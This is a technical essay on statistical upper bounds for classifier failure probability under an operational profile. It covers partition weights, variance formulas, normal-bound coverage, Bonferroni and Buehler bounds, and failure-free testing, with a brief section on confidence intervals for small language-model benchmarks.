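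The bootstrap measures only part of the error, however, so a small bootstrap variance is not evidence that the weights are right. Chen separates the error of a density estimate into random variation, which falls as n and h grow, and a bias that grows roughly with h². The bias arises because smoothing lowers peaks and fills valleys. Suppose the true profile had a round hump with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. With normal bumps and the bandwidth of 0.2 that Zhao and colleagues used, the estimated hump would be on average only a fifth as high as the true one. Every bootstrap density would be too low by about the same amount, so the variance would not reflect this error. Chen warns that intervals that ignore the bias may cover the true density substantially less often than stated. A hump this narrow is unlikely in Zhao and colleagues' example because they chose their bandwidth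 by cross-validation, which tries out bandwidths on held-back data.

### Whether the cell rates are independent

Adding the cells' variances requires the cells to be independent of one another, and the rate and weight within each cell's product to be independent too. Zhao and colleagues assume that all the rates and weights are independent, which is a safer assumption for the rates than for the weights. They concede that it is "hard to justify in practice" and make it largely to keep the mathematics tractable, but they consider the result useful as a first approximation.

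When assessors draw the test inputs for each cell separately, the sampling errors in the estimated failure rates are independent, whatever the true rates are. The classifier may have high true failure rates at night and in fog for the same reason, such as a shortage of dark images in its training data. But those rates are fixed, so drawing more failures at night than the true rate would suggest doesn't make an unlucky draw in fog more likely. A confidence bound concerns repeated sampling from one fixed classifier, so it requires only that the sampling errors be independent.

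A Bayesian assessor also needs beliefs about different cells to be independent, because the variances in a Bayesian analysis describe beliefs about the true failure rates. Pietrantuono and colleagues consider independence plausible if evidence of poor reliability in one cell would not change the assessor's opinion of another. Someone who suspects that the shortage of dark images causes failures would not meet this condition, because several failures at night would make them expect more in fog too. The variance of the belief about P then has an extra term, 2w_i w_j Cov(F_i, F_j), for each pair of cells. Cov, the covariance, is the average product of the two rates' deviations from their means, and is positive if the rates tend to be above or below their means together. Pietrantuono and colleagues suggest modelling this dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into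 a joint one, but they know of no reliable way to observe the strength of the dependence from outside.

Errors in the testing procedure can have the same effect. If one person labels all the images and overlooks a tenth of the failures, every cell's estimate is too low by about a tenth, and so is P̂. In the method for small cells, where a cell contains no labelled data, Zhao and colleagues take the majority vote of the classifier's own predictions in that cell as the correct label. If the classifier is wrong throughout a region with no labelled data, its wrong predictions will be taken as correct, and every cell there will appear almost free of failures.

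How much a common error matters depends on the number of cells. For the traffic-light reader, even a perfect correlation between the night and fog errors would raise the standard deviation only from 0.00021 to 0.00026. But suppose that m cells each contribute an error with the same standard deviation s, and that every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum is then

m s² (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

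With 62,500 cells and a correlation of 0.01, the factor in brackets is 626, so the true standard deviation is 25 times the one computed under independence. This is because even a small error common to all the cells does not cancel out the way independent errors largely do over so many cells.

### Weights must sum to one

The weights can't be independent, since every input falls into exactly one cell. If the assessor overestimates the share of fog, they must underestimate the share of something else. The sum of the estimated weights is always 1 and so has no variance, which means that

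Σ V(W_i) + Σ Cov(W_i, W_j) = 0

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cells. The covariances therefore have to add up to a negative number that exactly cancels the variances.

Zhao and colleagues cite Pietrantuono and colleagues as an example of others who assume independence. That is true of the rates, but Pietrantuono and colleagues do model the dependence between the weights, with a Dirichlet distribution, an idea they credit to a 1996 article by T. Adams. The distribution has one parameter α_i for each cell, which behaves like a count of inputs. An assessor with no prior preference starts with every α_i at 1 and adds 1 to the parameter of a cell whenever an input falls into it. If A is the sum of the parameters, the mean weight of cell i is w_i = α_i/A, and its variance is

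V(W_i) = w_i(1 − w_i)/(A + 1)

The covariance follows from the fact that merging two cells gives another Dirichlet distribution, in which the merged cell has the parameter α_i + α_j. The variance of W_i + W_j is therefore (w_i + w_j)(1 − w_i − w_j)/(A + 1). It must also equal V(W_i) + V(W_j) + 2Cov(W_i, W_j). Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling leaves

Cov(W_i, W_j) = −w_i w_j/(A + 1)

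Now treat the failure rates as known, so that only the weights contribute to the uncertainty about P. Adding up all the variances and covariances, each multiplied by the rates of the cells involved, gives

variance due to the weights = Σ w_i (p_i − P)²/(A + 1)

This is the between-cell variance again. Proportional sampling with known weights removes it, but estimating the weights from a limited number of records brings it back, divided by the number of records instead of the number of tests. It is zero if all cells fail at the same rate, because moving inputs between cells then doesn't change P. The formula of Zhao and colleagues leaves out the covariances and gives Σ p_i² w_i(1 − w_i)/(A + 1) instead, which is always at least as large and is above zero even when all cells fail at the same rate.

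Foresters have used the same result for decades. Chojnacky's *Double Sampling for Stratification* (1998) describes how the US Forest Service estimates timber and other resources in the western interior of the country. Staff first classify points on aerial photographs, one per square kilometre, as timberland, woodland, other land or water. They then take ground measurements at one point in 25. The photographs supply the weights and the ground plots supply the averages for each type of land, just as unlabelled images and tests do for a classifier. The variance has one part for the ground measurements and another for the differences between land types. The second part is divided by the number of photo points, and foresters drop it where maps give the exact area of each type.

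For the traffic-light reader with 1,000 unlabelled images, the weights contribute 17.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the variance of P̂. Leaving out the covariances would give 17.9 × 10⁻⁹. The two values are close because most of the uncertainty comes from one rare cell with a high failure rate. With 10,000 unlabelled images, the contribution would fall to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, and the standard deviation of P̂ would return to 0.00021.

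The difference is greater in an invented example from Pietrantuono and colleagues. A service with five partitions receives 4,000 requests, split 300, 800, 1,500, 1,000 and 400, and fails on two, one, one, one and none of them, respectively. With uniform priors for the failure rates, the mean failure probability is 0.0025. Leaving out the covariances would double the variance due to the weights, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, but either figure is negligible beside the 617 × 10⁻⁹ due to the failure rates. In general, leaving out the Dirichlet covariances adds at most P²/(A + 1) to the variance. With 1,000 records, that maximum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3% of P, and the omission is cautious because it overstates the variance.

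### Smoothed weights err together

Weights from a kernel density differ because one data point raises the density over a whole neighbourhood. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, each cell was 0.004 wide and each kernel had a standard deviation of 0.2, or 50 cell widths. Adjacent cells therefore get their weights from nearly the same data points. If the data were spread fairly evenly, the errors in two adjacent weights would have a correlation above 0.99.

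If the weights sum to one, some covariances must still be negative, but these occur between distant cells. *Empirical estimation of entropy functionals with confidence* (2010) shows that, for bumps with a sharp edge, estimates at two points have a positive covariance if the bumps around them overlap and a negative one if they do not. The formula multiplies each covariance by both cells' failure rates, so its effect on the result for P depends on where the classifier fails. In the example, failures clustered along the border between the two classes. Neighbouring cells on the border therefore have a positive covariance and two non-zero failure rates, while many pairs with a negative covariance include a cell where the classifier hardly ever fails. In that case, leaving out the covariances understates the variance.

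The understatement can be large. Take 100 neighbouring cells with the same weight and failure rate. The standard deviation of their sum is 10 times that of one cell if the errors in their weights are independent, because the errors partly cancel, but 100 times if the errors are perfectly correlated. For their 62,500 cells, Zhao and colleagues report a mean of 0.004891 and a 97.5% normal bound only 0.000008 higher. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.000004, less than a thousandth of the mean. (Their table gives 0.000004 as the variance, but the bound only fits if it is the standard deviation.) A standard deviation this small is hard to trust when the formula behind it treats the errors of neighbouring weights as unrelated.

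Kernel weights don't automatically sum to one either, since bumps near the edge extend beyond the input space. If data were spread evenly over the unit square, normal bumps with a bandwidth of 0.2 would place about 29% of the probability outside it. The cell weights would then sum to about 0.71, and P̂ would be roughly 29% too low unless the assessor rescaled the weights.

The assessor can include the covariances without estimating each one separately. For each of the B bootstrap densities, the assessor rescales the weights and computes the whole sum Σ w_i p̂_i. The variance of these B sums includes the covariances, because neighbouring weights rise and fall together in each bootstrap density just as they would with new data. The estimated rates p̂_i stay the same throughout, so the computation needs no further tests. This method does not remove the smoothing bias.

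Dong and colleagues handle the variance differently for images, which have far too many cells to test one by one. They compress the images into a short list of features, fit the kernel density to those features, and test small regions around k images chosen at random from the data. They estimate P as the average of the k regions' failure rates, weighted by density. The variance of this estimate is the weighted spread of those rates around their average, divided by k − 1. They leave out the variances of the individual rates and weights because they assume the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty.

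This does little harm for the rates, because sampling errors in the rates also increase the spread that the formula measures. The weights are more of a problem, because if one region carried half of the total weight, the average could be no more precise than an average over four equally weighted regions, but the formula would still divide by k − 1. The density may also be counted twice if the data come from real use and each image has the same chance of selection, since high-density parts of the input space then already supply more of the k regions. Weighting the regions by density as well would give those parts too much influence on the mean, and no variance formula would reveal this error.

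### Experiments with web services

Pietrantuono and colleagues tested the Dirichlet model on five public web services for text-processing tasks such as detecting a text's language or splitting it into sentences. They divided each service's inputs into four to six partitions by the type and validity of each part of a request. A service failed if it crashed, rejected a valid request or accepted an invalid one.

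They first ran 500 tests on each service, with every partition equally likely. To create a different "true" profile, they changed the probability of each partition by a random amount of up to 0.3 in either direction, set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They then sent the service 2,500 requests under this profile, in five rounds of 500, and used the results to update both the weights and the failure rates. They estimated the true failure probability from a further 10,000 requests. For comparison, they also used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements.

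| Service | After 500 tests | After 2,500 requests in use | Kalman filter | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Renku | 0.289 | 0.265 | 0.237 | 0.249 |
| Sonnet | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| Idyl E3 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Verso | 0.213 | 0.203 | 0.233 | 0.198 |

The average error fell from 0.024 after testing to 0.005 after use. Pietrantuono and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude drop, but it is closer to a factor of five. The Kalman filter was more accurate only for Renku, and its average error, 0.038, was larger than the original test results' error.

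The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to divide the failures in use by the 2,500 requests. Since those requests followed the true profile, this proportion needs no weights. Based on the binomial variance, it should differ from the measured true value by about 0.006 on average over the five services, which is nearly as good as the Dirichlet model. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the new data rather than from how the model combines them. The model does add a full distribution for P. For Prose, the distribution after testing had a standard deviation of 0.013, but its mean was 0.052 too high, an error of about four standard deviations. That distribution described the uncertainty under the test profile, which differed from the profile in use.

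The advantage of separate cells is clearer when the profile changes during use, because the assessor can discard the old weights and keep the failure rates. In a second experiment, Pietrantuono and colleagues changed the profile after the first 2,500 of 5,000 requests. They compared a model that kept all past counts for the weights with a method that chose how much of the past to keep. The method builds several Dirichlet distributions from shorter or longer histories and selects the one under which the latest counts are most probable.

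| Average error over the five services | Smaller change (up to 0.3) | Larger change (up to 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test results | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| All past counts kept | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Length of history chosen | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| Kalman filter | 0.068 | 0.071 |

Choosing the length of the history gave the most accurate of the four estimates for every service after both changes. The estimate could still be far off. For Renku after the larger change, it was 0.094 when the true value was 0.029.

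These results come from a single run of each scenario and compare only the means of the distributions with the true values. Pietrantuono and colleagues leave repeated runs and a comparison of intervals to later work, so the experiments do not show how often an upper bound from the model would lie above the true P. The services also failed on 2% to 29% of requests, so 500 tests produce plenty of failures, whereas a classifier that is a candidate for a safety claim may produce no failures in most of its cells.

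## The upper bound from a normal quantile

The estimate for the traffic-light reader is 0.00085, with a standard deviation of 0.00021. The normal bound combines two such figures into one upper bound:

U = P̂ + z√V̂

Here V̂ is the estimated variance of P̂, and z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution: 1.645 for a 95% bound and 1.96 for a 97.5% bound. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both use this formula. For the reader it gives

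U = 0.00085 + 1.645 × 0.00021 = 0.0012

The bound for the whole classifier is hard to believe. The exact 95% bound for the daylight cell is 0.0030, so daylight failures alone could contribute as much as 0.0027 to P, more than twice the bound for the whole classifier.

### The central-limit argument

Suppose first that P̂ follows a normal distribution around P and that the testers know its true variance V. The bound is then too low only when P̂ lies more than z standard deviations below P, which happens in 5% of campaigns for z = 1.645. The central limit theorem supports the assumption of normality, because a sum of many independent random terms is approximately normal if no single term accounts for much of the variance. The testers then replace V with their estimate V̂, which has little effect on how often the bound is too low if V̂ is nearly always close to V.

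Zhao and colleagues apply the central limit theorem inside each cell. A cell's failure rate is an average over many tests and its weight is an average over many data points, so they treat both as normal. Dong and colleagues add that the product of two normal variables is approximately normal and that a sum of normal variables is exactly normal. The claim about products holds when the failure rate or the weight has a small relative error, but the failure count is not normally distributed in a cell where the classifier almost never fails. With thousands of cells, it is better to apply the theorem to the sum across cells, which doesn't require each cell to be normal.

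To see when it works, write u_i = w_i/n_i for the amount that one failure in cell i adds to the estimate, so that P̂ = Σ u_i x_i. Let λ_i = n_i p_i be the expected number of failures in the cell. If the weights are known and the failure rates are small,

variance of P̂ ≈ Σ u_i² λ_i

skewness of P̂ ≈ Σ u_i³ λ_i / (Σ u_i² λ_i)^(3/2)

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and a normal distribution has a skewness of 0. With a single cell the formula reduces to 1/√λ, so the skewness is 0.1 with 100 expected failures and 1 with one expected failure.

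The normal bound is reliable when many cells contribute to P̂ and each has several failures, but it can also be reliable when most cells have none. For example, if 1,000 equally weighted cells get 100 tests each and all have a true failure rate of 0.001, about nine cells in ten will show no failure. The testers can still expect 100 failures in all, each of which adds the same small amount to the estimate. The skewness of P̂ is then 0.1, and the nominal 95% bound is at or above P in about 94% of campaigns.

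For the traffic-light reader, by contrast, one daylight failure adds 0.0009 to the estimate, ten times as much as a night failure and 90 times as much as a fog failure. If the true failure rates were 0.001 in daylight, 0.005 at night and 0.04 in fog, the expected number of failures would be 46, but the estimate's skewness would be 0.93, the same as for a single cell with about 1.2 expected failures. About 45 of the 46 would come from night and fog, which have too little weight to reduce the skewness much.

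A tester can check for this problem without knowing the true rates by comparing u_i with the margin z√V̂. In the example with 1,000 cells, one more failure adds 0.00001 to the estimate, much less than the margin of about 0.00016. For the traffic-light reader, one daylight failure adds 0.0009, more than the margin of 0.00035. If the classifier had failed on one of the 1,000 daylight images, the normal bound would have been 0.0033 instead of 0.0012.

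### How often the bound holds for the traffic-light reader

For any set of true failure rates, the binomial distribution gives the coverage of the bound. The earlier rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.04 make P equal to 0.0009 + 0.00045 + 0.0004 = 0.00175. With these rates, whether the bound covers P depends almost entirely on whether any daylight image fails.

With probability 0.999^1000, or 36.8%, none does. Night and fog must then lift the bound to 0.00175 by themselves. That takes about ten night failures instead of the expected five, or slightly fewer with many fog failures, and happens in only about 3% of these campaigns. In the other 63.2% of campaigns at least one daylight image fails, the bound is at least 0.0023, and it always covers P. The coverage is therefore

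0.632 + 0.368 × 0.03 = 0.64

A bound stated at 95% confidence is too low in more than a third of campaigns. The same calculation for other daylight rates, with night and fog unchanged, gives these results.

| True daylight rate | P | Campaigns with no daylight failure | Coverage of the 95% normal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00085 | 100% | 89% |
| 0.0005 | 0.00130 | 61% | 59% |
| 0.001 | 0.00175 | 37% | 64% |
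| 0.002 | 0.00265 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.003 | 0.00355 | 5% | 82% |

Coverage falls short even if the reader never fails in daylight, because most of the variance then comes from the night cell, where five expected failures are too few for a good normal bound. Coverage drops again between 0.002 and 0.003 because campaigns with exactly one daylight failure start to give bounds below P.

Raising the confidence level does not fix the low coverage. With z = 2.326, the value for a nominal 99% bound, coverage is still only about two thirds at a daylight failure rate of 0.001. This is because when no daylight image fails, the estimated standard deviation that z multiplies includes no contribution from daylight.

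The second step of the argument fails here, not the first. At a daylight rate of 0.001, the true standard deviation of P̂ is 0.00092. If the testers knew this figure and used it in the formula, the bound would cover P in more than 99.9% of campaigns. P̂ is skewed, with a long tail above P and a short one below, which by itself makes an upper bound conservative. The bound fails because the testers estimate the variance from the same few failures as the mean. If a campaign happens to find no daylight failures, both estimates are too small.

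### The published bounds for three datasets

Zhao and colleagues report normal bounds for three sets of points in a square. The first set comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge, and they generated the other two, one with sparse training data and one with dense. Dong and colleagues report the same numbers. The last two columns of the table recompute the 97.5% bound, first treating the printed "variance" as a standard deviation and then as a variance.

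| Dataset | Cells | Mean | Printed "variance" | Printed 97.5% bound | Bound if the figure is a standard deviation | Bound if it is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 62,500 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

The printed bounds match the first calculation in all three rows, to within rounding. Either the column heading is wrong and the figures are standard deviations, or the figures are variances and someone forgot to take the square root. If they are variances, the correct bound for the Siemens data would be 0.0088, nearly twice the printed one.

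The number of cells helps decide between the two. Cell i contributes at most w_i² p_i/n_i to the variance, so if every cell has n tests, the total variance is at most the largest weight times P/n. With 62,500 cells of equal weight (0.000016 each), this bound is 0.000016 × 0.004891/n. The standard deviation is then at most 0.000009 with 1,000 tests per cell and 0.000004 with 5,000, so a value as small as 0.000004 is plausible under the formula.

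A variance of 0.000004, on the other hand, would mean a standard deviation of 0.002, which the formula can hardly produce. The kernel density used for the weights has bumps with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its height can't exceed 1/(2π × 0.2²), or about 4, and no cell can weigh more than 0.000064. Even with a single test per cell, the errors in the failure rates would give a standard deviation of less than 0.0006. The errors in the weights could make up the difference only if they were typically more than three times the weights. So the heading is almost certainly wrong, and the printed bounds follow from the formula.

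These datasets also meet the condition that many cells contribute. The plain average of the cell failure rates in the Siemens data is 0.002982, which over 62,500 cells adds up to just over 186. Since no rate can exceed 1, at least 187 cells must have a failure rate above zero, and none of them can have much weight. A normal shape is therefore a reasonable assumption. The variance is again doubtful, this time because the formula treats the errors of neighbouring weights as independent. The classifier's ordinary test error of 0.0180 is also more than three times the bound, and the sampling error in the formula is far too small to explain the gap.

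For images, Zhao and colleagues give only means, because the method they borrowed for estimating cell failure rates did not provide a variance. Dong and colleagues compute normal bounds for images from a random sample of small regions, weighted by the operational profile. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimated variance oscillated as they added regions, and the upper bound stayed relatively loose. They attribute both to very uneven weights. As with the heavy cell, adding one region with a large weight can change both the mean and the variance. On CIFAR-10, where the weights were more even, the weighted and unweighted results were closer.

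### Repairs

Several methods improve the normal interval for a single failure rate. How useful they are for a weighted sum depends on whether they give a positive variance to a cell with no observed failures.

One repair is to compute the bound on a logarithmic scale. This keeps the lower end of an interval above zero and allows for a longer upper tail. The upper bound becomes

U = P̂ × exp(z√V̂/P̂)

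For the traffic-light reader this gives 0.0013 instead of 0.0012. V̂ is unchanged, so the daylight cell still adds nothing. Transforming each cell separately does not help either, because the logarithm of an estimated rate of 0 is undefined.

The bootstrap, used in the previous section to imitate repeated collection of usage data, can also imitate repeated testing. The tester draws 1,000 results with replacement from each cell's 1,000 results, recomputes P̂, repeats this many times and takes the 95th percentile as the upper bound. All 1,000 daylight results are passes, so the daylight estimate is 0 in every repetition, and the bound is 0.0012. Versions of the bootstrap that correct the percentiles for bias and skewness also draw only passes from the daylight cell.

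Adding pseudo-counts does change the result for the daylight cell. Agresti and Coull proposed adding two imaginary failures and two imaginary passes to the data before computing the normal interval. Anglin applies the idea to the bootstrap by adding one or two of each to the sample before drawing from it, so some draws include imaginary failures. In her simulations, both methods were more accurate than the plain normal interval and the plain percentile bootstrap.

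The next table applies the repairs to the traffic-light reader. The last column gives approximate coverage if the true rates are 0.001, 0.005 and 0.04.

| Method | 95% upper bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0012 | 64% |
| Normal on a log scale | 0.0013 | 65% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0012 | 65% |
| Bootstrap with one failure and one pass added per cell | 0.0036 | over 99% |
| Normal with two failures and two passes added per cell | 0.0050 | over 99% |
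| Normal with the same pseudo-counts in the variance only | 0.0030 | over 99% |

Pseudo-counts repair the coverage, but adding them to every cell biases the estimate upward. With two failures added per cell, the estimate for the reader rises from 0.00085 to 0.0028, mostly because of the two failures added for daylight. If each cell has n tests, two extra failures per cell raise a small P̂ by about 2/n, no matter how many cells there are. With 62,500 cells and 1,000 tests in each, the tester would be adding 125,000 imaginary failures to 62.5 million real tests, and the estimate could never fall below about 0.002, even if every test passed.

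The bound in the last row of the table avoids this by leaving P̂ unchanged and using the pseudo-counts only to compute V̂. It covers P in at least 95% of campaigns at all five daylight rates in the earlier coverage table, but this level is not guaranteed at other rates. At a daylight rate of 0.004, coverage is only about 93%, because campaigns with a single daylight failure often give a bound below P. Methods that start from the exact binomial distribution can guarantee the stated level, though their bounds are usually higher.

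### The dispute over small language-model tests

Researchers who test language models have recently argued over the same formula. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends reporting every score with a standard error derived from the central limit theorem, and using the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. When groups of questions are related, such as several about one passage of text, it recommends adjusting the standard error for the grouping.

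Bowyer and colleagues accept this for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones, which they say are becoming more common because expert questions are expensive. Their examples include a set of 15 competition math problems and a benchmark with an average of 55 questions per task. They also object to pooling, because a large benchmark often consists of smaller sub-tasks whose questions come from different distributions. They want each sub-task to have its own interval, and the normal approximation fails again at that size.

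In their simulations, with 3 to 100 questions per test, bootstrap and normal intervals both contained the true accuracy less often than stated. Another experiment grouped the questions so that a model would do better on some groups than on others. In small samples, neither the plain normal interval nor the one adjusted for grouping reached its stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached it at every sample size. Testers of a classifier have the same problem when many frames come from one drive.

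Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval is good enough when its assumptions hold. They still favor the alternatives, because it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. They deliberately do not name a sample size at which the normal interval becomes safe. They also respond to the objection that Bayesian intervals depend on the prior. They use a uniform prior, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal interval's even when they drew the true accuracies from quite different distributions.

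Later work mostly agrees that the normal interval should be replaced, but not on what should replace it. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson's interval, even for as few as three attempts at a task. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) supports Bayesian intervals, provided the evaluator can specify appropriate priors.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed reply, comparing methods for 15 to 100 test items on artificial data and on samples from real benchmarks. Arawjo also recommends Wilson's interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items, where it was overconfident nearly everywhere. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same questions. Bonett and Price's adjusted normal interval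 had better worst-case coverage in this setting than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also deteriorated beyond about 125 items. A suitably corrected normal interval can therefore beat a Bayesian one, even in small samples.

When a classifier rarely fails, the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on how many failures the tests produce and how much each one adds to the estimate, rather than on the number of tests. Bowyer and colleagues warn in their paper's title against using the central limit theorem with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but the daylight cell has 1,000 tests and its variance estimate is still zero. The argument about sub-tasks rules out a normal interval for each small cell, but the sum over many low-weight cells can be close to normal even when no individual cell's estimate is.

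The recommended replacements also need care when summed across cells. If an assessor gives every cell a uniform prior and adds up the posterior means, the estimate is too high by about 1/n when failures are rare, because the prior acts like one extra failure and one extra pass in each cell.

An assessor can reduce that bias by estimating the cells together instead of one at a time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, proposes generalised linear mixed models for benchmarks. Such a model can treat the difficulties of individual questions as draws from a common distribution and estimate that distribution from all the answers. Applied to cells, it would give daylight a failure rate above zero by using data from the other cells. Thousands of similar cells would provide plenty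 of information about the common distribution, but with only three, the daylight rate would depend heavily on how closely the assessor assumes daylight resembles night and fog.

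## Upper bounds that hold with few or no failures

The normal bound leaves out the uncertainty about cells without failures, such as daylight. A bound that keeps its coverage has to allow for failure rates that the tests could easily have missed. It also matters how far the bound allows for such misses in several cells at once, because the tests may well have missed a high failure rate in one cell but are much less likely to have done so in every cell.

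### Adding a separate bound for each cell

The simplest safe method is to compute an exact bound for each cell, multiply it by the cell's weight, and add the results. If each of three cell bounds had 95% confidence, the chance that at least one was too low could be as high as 14%. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the total allowed error α equally among the m cells, so the chance that any cell bound is too low is at most m × α/m = α. If all the cell bounds hold, their weighted sum is a valid bound on the overall failure probability.

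For the traffic-light reader, α/m is 0.05/3, so each cell needs a bound with 98.3% confidence.

| Cell | Weight | Failures in 1,000 tests | Exact 98.3% bound | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (daylight) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.00368 |
| 2 (night) | 0.09 | 5 | 0.0123 | 0.00110 |
| 3 (fog) | 0.01 | 40 | 0.0553 | 0.00055 |
| All | 1.00 | 45 | | 0.0053 |

The bound of 0.0053 is more than six times the estimate of 0.00085, and over two thirds of it comes from daylight. Because the testers sample each cell independently, they can use a slightly larger error share for each, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), named after Šidák, but here that lowers the bound by only about 0.3%. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* attributes this version of the sum to Wright (1991).

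The sum gets much looser as the number of cells grows. Suppose an assessor divides the input space into 100 cells of equal weight, runs 100 tests in each, and sees no failures. For 95% confidence overall, each cell's bound needs 99.95% confidence, which makes it 1 − 0.0005^(1/100), or 7.3%. (The shortcut −ln α/n would give 7.6%.) The weighted sum is also 7.3%, because it assumes that every cell's failure rate is at its upper bound at once. If that were true, the chance of passing all 10,000 tests would be about 1 in 10^330.

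### Buehler's method

Robert Buehler avoided this problem in 1957 by considering all the cells' results together. As Dinev (2015), in *Buehler confidence regions and the comparison of diagnostic tests*, recounts, Buehler wanted a bound on the product of several success probabilities, each with its own tests. The method works just as well for a weighted sum:

1. The assessor chooses a number T that ranks all possible test results from best to worst, such as the estimate P̂.
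2. For each combination of cell failure rates, the assessor computes the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed.
3. The assessor discards every combination for which this probability is below α.
4. The bound is the largest P among the combinations that remain.

If t is the observed value of T, the bound is

U(t) = max { Σ w_i p_i : Pr(T ≤ t) ≥ α }

where the probability depends on the rates p_1, …, p_m. With a single cell, this is the exact bound of Clopper and Pearson, and the same argument shows that its coverage is at least 1 − α.

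At the same confidence level, no other upper bound that never falls as T rises can be lower than Buehler's for any result. Suppose a rival bound were lower for some result t. Then some combination of rates would have a P above the rival bound and still give a result of t or better with a probability of at least α. The rival bound would be too low for all of those results, so it would fail too often. (If the probability is exactly α, a slightly different choice of rates raises it above α in ordinary cases.) According to *The efficiency of Buehler confidence limits*, Buehler pointed out this property and Dinev proves it for very general models. Lloyd and Kabaila (2003), in *On the Optimality and Limitations of Buehler Bounds*, note that the method is central to reliability theory but that few statisticians outside that field know of it. They also found that the original construction needs a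 small change to be well defined in every case.

For the traffic-light reader, ranking results by P̂ gives a 95% bound of about 0.0034, compared with 0.0053 for the Bonferroni sum. The failure rates that produce the 0.0034 bound are 0.3% on daylight images, 7% on fog images and zero on night images. The night rate can't be zero, because five night tests failed. Buehler's method still keeps this combination because it uses only the probability of an estimate of 0.00085 or less, not which cells the failures came from.

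A better ranking can therefore lower the bound. Kabaila (2001), in *Better Buehler confidence limits*, proves that in large samples Buehler's method is less conservative if the assessor ranks results by an approximate upper limit instead of an estimate. The normal bound is one such limit. Its coverage is insufficient on its own, but Buehler's method uses it only to rank the results.

The main practical difficulty is searching for the worst combination of rates. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes a version by Wendell and Schmee (1996) for finite populations. This version ranks results by the estimate and tries every way of distributing the failures among the cells. It becomes infeasible beyond about three cells. With ten cells of 400 items each and 300 failures in all, there are about 6 × 10^16 ways to distribute the failures.

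The same text proposes a faster method. It computes, for each cell, the probability of seeing as few failures as were observed, and combines these probabilities with a formula by R. A. Fisher. A simple procedure then finds the worst combination, even for many cells. For the 100 clean cells, the resulting bound is 1.2%, far below the Bonferroni sum but about 40 times Buehler's bound. For the traffic-light reader, it is 0.0061, higher than the Bonferroni sum.

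### When no test fails in any cell

If every test passes, the search is unnecessary. A campaign without failures comes first in any sensible ranking, so the bound doesn't depend on the choice of T and can be derived in a few steps.

The probability that all tests pass is the product of (1 − p_i)^n_i over the cells. Buehler's method keeps the combinations for which this is at least α. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), every such combination satisfies

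e^(−Σ n_i p_i) ≥ α, and therefore Σ n_i p_i ≤ ln(1/α)

The left side of the second inequality is the expected number of failures in the whole campaign. At 95% confidence it can be at most 3.0, however many cells there are. Now write P in terms of these expected failures:

P = Σ w_i p_i = Σ (w_i/n_i) × n_i p_i ≤ max(w_i/n_i) × Σ n_i p_i

Combining the two inequalities gives

P ≤ ln(1/α) × max(w_i/n_i)

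The worst case places all three expected failures in the cell where each failure would add most to P. If the testers sample in proportion to use, then n_i = w_i n and every ratio w_i/n_i equals 1/n. The bound is then ln(1/α)/n, or about 3/n when α = 0.05, the same as for n tests drawn without cells.

For the 100 clean cells, every ratio is 0.01/100 = 0.0001, so the bound is 0.03%. The Bonferroni sum for the same data was 7.3%, nearly 250 times as high.

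No allocation of the tests can bring the bound below 3/n. The weights add up to 1 and the numbers of tests add up to n, so at least one ratio w_i/n_i must be 1/n or more. Dividing the input space therefore can't reduce the number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim, unless the assessor has other evidence about some of the cells. If all 3,000 tests of the traffic-light reader had passed, the equal split would have given a bound of 3.0 × 0.9/1,000 = 0.0027, while allocating the tests in proportion to use would have given 0.0010.

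### When the tests do not match real use

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) give the derivation in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They wanted to know what a test campaign without failures shows about the failure probability when its inputs did not follow the operational profile. Their main example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. At the Sizewell B power station in England, this software passed 5,000 simulated emergencies in support of a claimed failure probability of 0.001. At 99% confidence, 5,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 4.6/5,000, or about 0.0009, but only if the mix of emergencies in the tests matches the mix in operation.

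Bishop and Povyakalo measure the mismatch between testing and use with a scale factor S, the largest ratio of a cell's weight in use to its share of the tests. The bound is S times what it would be if the shares matched the weights, so n tests count as n/S matched tests. The equal split of the traffic-light tests gave daylight a third of the tests but 0.9 of the use. S is therefore 2.7, and 3,000 tests without a failure would count as 1,111. The tests at night and in fog would not lower the bound.

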